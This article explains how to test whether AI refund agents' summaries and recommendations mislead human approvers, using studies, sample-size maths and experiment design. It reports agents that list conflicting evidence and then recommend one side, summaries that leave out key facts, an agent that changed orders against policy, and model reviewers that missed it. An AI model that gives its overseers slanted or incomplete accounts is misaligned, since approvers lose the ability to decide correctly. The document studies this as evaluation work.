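An agent can list the evidence on both sides fairly and then recommend something the list doesn't support. Xu tested this with newer models than those in the voting panel. The newer models could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. Xu instructed them not to pick a side when the evidence was mixed, and included three worked examples in the instructions.

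The models still picked a side for 21% to 48% of the 150 claims labeled as conflicting. Xu then had each model list the evidence for and against every claim, and gave it that list when asking for the verdict.

| Model | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | Of those with a list, how many had opposing evidence on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
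| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

Making a list helped three of the four models, but each still gave one-sided verdicts that went against items it had just listed on roughly 9% to 18% of the conflicting claims. The list also made GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to wrongly call clear evidence conflicting, raising the rate from 9% to 20%.

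Some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable. Xu had two people review 20 of the claims, and they never both judged the same claim to be conflicting. The exact error rates therefore depend on labels that people may dispute. Newer models than these four are also available.

A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing "no promise on file" under the evidence against a refund and then recommending approval. The balanced list might make the approver trust the recommendation more. Unlike a fact-checker, the approver has to choose, and mixed evidence can still have a clear answer under the policy. Software could guard against this mistake by blocking a recommendation to approve, or marking it as an exception to the policy, when the record supports none of the policy's grounds for approval.

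Clear instructions also help. When Xu gave the models only the four possible answers and a brief definition of each, the share of conflicting claims that received a one-sided verdict rose to between 59% and 64%. A company should therefore give its agent an "evidence conflicts" option and explain when to use it.

A company that uses two or more models can also act on an objection from just one of them. In Xu's voting panel, majority rule produced one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of the claims with conflicting evidence. This fell to 10% when a verdict was accepted only if no model called the evidence conflicting, but correct verdicts on clear claims also fell, from 78% to 67%. In a refund queue, an objection could send the approver to the full record instead of deciding the case. In the coffee machine case, the approver would be sent there if even one model noticed that the customer claims a promise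 and the file contains none.

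## How a company can measure the effect of its summaries

The easiest figure for a company to check is the share of requests its approvers grant, but this is a poor guide to how many mistakes they make. Suppose one shop's agent requests 300 refunds, of which 270 are deserved, and the approver grants all 300. The approval rate is 100%, and the approver has made 30 mistakes. Another shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds, of which 500 are deserved, and the approver grants 400 of the deserved ones and 200 of the others. The approval rate there is 60%, but the approver has made 300 mistakes by refusing 100 deserved refunds and granting 200 undeserved ones.

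Comparing persuasive and plain-spoken customers within the queue doesn't work either, because the agent chooses which disputes to send. If it requests refunds for plain-spoken customers only when their cases are very strong, approvers may grant those requests more often, even though plain-spoken customers get fewer refunds overall.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, where estimates of a test's accuracy are wrong because only some patients receive the definitive test. Adjusting for differences in the recorded data may not help if whoever selects the cases also knows something that isn't recorded, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers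 with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. A refund agent, for example, has read the whole conversation, while the company's database may contain only the order and the amount.

A company can avoid these problems with an experiment in which it controls what the customer says and what the approver reads.

### Two customers with the same case

To test the agent, the company can write two versions of each dispute, one with a neutral customer and one with a persuasive customer. Both versions of the coffee-machine case have the same order data, emails and policy, and in both the customer says that the machine leaked from the first week and that staff promised an extension. The neutral customer says this once, while the persuasive customer also mentions the new baby, threatens a bad review and keeps pushing after a refusal.

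Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, used a similar method to test models that grade the work of contact-center staff. In 3,000 real transcripts, they varied one detail at a time, such as the staff member's name or politeness, to see whether a model's yes-or-no judgments changed.

A separate model checked whether each altered transcript kept its original meaning. The researchers discarded any that didn't and tried again up to three times. The model rejected 20% of the versions with ethnic or religious cues and 5% of those with a different style of speech. People then audited the altered transcripts and found that at least 98% had kept their meaning.

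Refund disputes need a stricter check because a persuasive customer can easily add new evidence. "Maria in your Leeds shop promised me two more weeks" is more specific than "staff promised an extension", and an agent could reasonably give it more weight. The company should list every claim and piece of evidence in the dispute, then have someone confirm that both versions contain all of them and no others.

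The company also needs to run each version several times, since models sometimes give different answers to the same input. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured this by rerunning the original transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.4% of its judgments when a detail changed and 1.3% when nothing did, so the details had a real effect. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.9% and 9.0%, so most of its changes could have been noise. Both models are out of date, but refund agents may be even noisier. In the returns experiment by Borkakoty and colleagues, GPT-5 reached the same outcome in only about a third of repeated runs.

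The contact-center study varied the staff member's behavior, not the customer's. The closest it came to testing persuasion was adding labels to the transcript, such as that the customer was a VIP or had threatened to cancel. These labels changed 9.6% of judgments on average, although they had no bearing on how well the staff member had handled the call. Telling the models to be fair had effects ranging from a 4.2-point drop to a 0.3-point rise in the overall rate of changed judgments. A company that adds such an instruction to its agent should run the matched conversations again to see whether it helped.

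Live chats are harder to match than finished transcripts, because the customer has to respond to whatever the agent writes. Companies often have another model play the customer, which probably makes persuasion look weaker than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people who played customers in airline and retail disputes. The models were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. The people were also playing a part, for pay, so a customer who has actually lost $240 may push harder than either group.

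*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A company could use two or three models to play the customer and also have some of its staff try to talk the agent into refunds.

For each conversation, the company should record whether the agent requested a concession, how much it asked for and what it recommended. The agent should write a summary even when it wouldn't request a concession. Otherwise, if it makes a request only for the persuasive customer in a pair, there will be no second summary to compare. The company can use decision drift and flip rate to describe how the requests differ, and the favorability bias score to describe which facts the summaries include.

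People should do at least part of the scoring, without knowing which customer each summary is about. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a model checking AI-written clinical notes scored 0.89 on content that was present but only 0.556 on omissions, even after the researchers added an instruction about omissions. Guessing would score 0.5.

### Eight versions of each summary

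The matched conversations show how the agent responds to persuasion, but not whether the summaries affect approvers' decisions. To test that, the company can give approvers closed or simulated disputes and vary three things in the summaries: whether the wording is plain or sympathetic, whether a key fact is present or missing, and whether the agent recommends approval or makes no recommendation. This gives eight versions of each summary. Software assigns the versions at random, and each approver sees each dispute only once.

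The hypothetical results below are for refunds that customers don't deserve, so every approval is a mistake.

| Key fact | Recommendation | Approved with plain wording | Approved with sympathetic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | 20% | 24% |
| Present | Approve | 30% | 34% |
| Missing | None | 40% | 56% |
| Missing | Approve | 50% | 66% |

A change's main effect is the average difference it makes across all the other conditions. Sympathetic wording adds 4 points in the first two rows and 16 in the last two, so its main effect is 10 points. The recommendation's main effect is also 10 points, and the missing fact's is 26.

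Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here, sympathetic wording adds 12 points more when the key fact is missing than when it is present. A company with these results should make sure every summary includes the fact before spending much effort on tone, because including it would also remove most of the effect of the wording. The recommendation adds 10 points in every case, so it does not interact with the wording or the fact.

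The company also needs disputes in which the customer deserves the refund and a key fact supports them, such as a day-12 email that did report the leak. Without these, the company couldn't count wrong denials. A later round could test recommendations to refuse and wording that casts suspicion on the customer, since unfavorable wording made professionals harsher in the medical experiments.

The sympathetic summaries shouldn't be more extreme than the agent's real ones. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with positive and negative AI summaries of products, acknowledges that real summaries tend to be more measured than the ones it used. The summaries from the matched conversations are a good source of realistic wording. If approvers can normally open the full record, they should be able to in the experiment too, and the software should log whether they do.

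At the end, the company can ask approvers what they noticed. In the search-engine experiment by Xu and colleagues, about 20% of participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary. The researchers don't think this necessarily means they weren't paying attention. The company should keep the decisions of approvers who answer incorrectly in its analysis, because wording can affect people who don't remember it.

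The measured effect will depend on which disputes the company tests. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had models decide refund and claim requests after seeing three similar past cases. In one test, they changed only the decisions recorded for the past cases, from "deny" to "approve". The model's approval rate rose by 13.1 points among requests it had sometimes approved and sometimes denied without past cases, but didn't rise among requests it had always denied. If human approvers respond similarly, a test that uses only close calls will exaggerate the effect on the whole queue. The company could include extra close calls but give each one less weight when it estimates the overall effect.

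The company should also randomize the order of the disputes. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions from past cases, one model approved requests 26.2 points less often if the past cases shown with them deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The requests may have looked weak by comparison, as they could to a human approver who has just read several strong cases.

### Deciding which decisions were wrong

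To count mistakes, the company needs to know the right answer for each dispute. Reviewers who aren't taking part as approvers should read the full record and the policy before the experiment, without seeing the agent's summary or recommendation. Two rates then describe the approvers' mistakes:

Wrong-approval rate = undeserved requests granted ÷ all undeserved requests

Wrong-denial rate = deserved requests refused ÷ all deserved requests

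Reviewers will often disagree with each other. In Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people judged whether an AI agent had followed policy in 120 airline and retail conversations. They agreed on 65%. After a meeting to settle what counted as compliance, they judged the conversations again and agreed on 74%. Much of that could still be chance, because both called most conversations compliant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

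Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The second round had a kappa of 0.306, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 63% of the conversations. A company that reported only the 74% raw agreement would make its reviewers look much more reliable than they were. Im kept the original judgments and a written reason for each disagreement that the two people settled, which is worth copying.

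Using a model as the reviewer would be risky. In 11 of the conversations, the agent had changed a customer's booking or order against the policy. A model that read the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on how much of the conversation it saw. The strongest model Im tried passed 6. When given the policy, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that were fine.

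Under a vague policy, a request may have no right answer. Borkakoty and colleagues asked experts which outcomes were plausible for 10 of the study's return requests. There were 4.1 plausible outcomes per request on average, and the experts disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. Those requests were all ambiguous, so an ordinary queue should have fewer such cases.

Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "approve", "deny" or "the policy doesn't settle this". The company can calculate error rates from the disputes with a clear answer. It should report the unsettled ones separately rather than discard them, because wording may matter most there. It can measure a summary's effect on these disputes without knowing the right answer. If approvers grant the same unsettled request 70% of the time with sympathetic wording and 50% of the time with plain wording, the agent's wording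 is changing the outcome of some cases that the policy doesn't settle.

### How many decisions the test needs

In the earlier example, a persuasive customer had a 71% chance of approval and a plain-spoken one 59%. To look for a gap like this, the company can send approvers the summaries from its matched conversations. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means that the test would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly:

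n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.59 and p₂ = 0.71, this is 7.84 × (0.2419 + 0.2059) ÷ 0.0144, or about 244 independent cases per group and 488 in total.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. The same example assumed that approvers grant 80% of requests with a sympathetic summary and 50% of those with a plain one, and detecting a difference that large takes only about 36 cases per group. If the company improved the agent's writing until the gap between customers was just 3 points, it would need almost 4,000 cases per group to detect it. Finding no effect in a small test after such a fix therefore doesn't prove that the effect is gone. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a main effect of the same size.

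The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, which isn't true when each approver judges many cases, because some approvers are more lenient than others. If each approver sees only one kind of summary, the company has to multiply the number by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per approver, and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between approvers. If each approver handles 20 cases and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 476 decisions from 24 approvers. If ρ is 0.10, each group needs about 708 decisions from 36 approvers.

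Few companies have that many approvers. A company needs fewer if each approver sees both kinds of summary, on different disputes, because a lenient approver then raises both approval rates. The company also needs plenty of different disputes, since hundreds of decisions about the same ten would mostly show how people react to those ten. Hossain and colleagues allowed for both problems with a statistical model that gave each participant and each type of scenario its own baseline approval rate.

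### Comparing the old screen with a new one

Once the company knows which part of the summary causes mistakes, it can redesign the approval screen and assign approvers at random to the old or new version. It should leave faulty summaries in the test and block the resulting payments instead. The Home Office removed faulty summaries from its asylum pilot, so it couldn't measure their effect.

The company should report wrong approvals and wrong denials separately, because a screen that makes people refuse everything would eliminate wrong approvals. It should also decide in advance how large an increase in wrong denials it will accept. Hossain and colleagues estimated that organizing the evidence around its consequences lowered approvals of harmless requests by 1.7 points compared with a log in time order. But the 95% interval ran from a drop of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5, so they couldn't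 rule out a drop of more than five points.

The better screen can depend on how common bad requests are. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and people made 19.2 mistakes per 100 decisions with the organized screen and 22.5 with the log. If people wrongly approved unsafe requests and wrongly denied safe ones at the same rates as in the experiment, but only 5% of requests were unsafe, they would make 14.7 mistakes per 100 decisions with the organized screen and 13.5 with the log. The differences between these screens may be due to chance, but the calculation shows why a company should apply both error rates to the mix of requests in its own queue. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the company should give it more weight.

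Time per case matters because approvers with a long queue may stop doing the extra checks if the screen is slow to use. The company should measure it over several weeks, since approvers may open every link on the first day and none by the end of the month.

Approvers should also rate their confidence in each decision, and the company should compare the ratings for right and wrong decisions. Average confidence can rise because people become surer of wrong answers. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new interface made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy better when the screen showed more evidence. The Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the organized screen.

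Asking approvers a few questions about the dispute can help explain the result. Hossain and colleagues found that people answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 81.7% with the organized screen. In the coffee machine case, the company could ask approvers what the day-12 email was about. An approver who answers "the leak" has been misled about the facts. One who answers "a missing part" and still grants the refund may be following the recommendation, feeling sorry for the customer or reading the policy differently.
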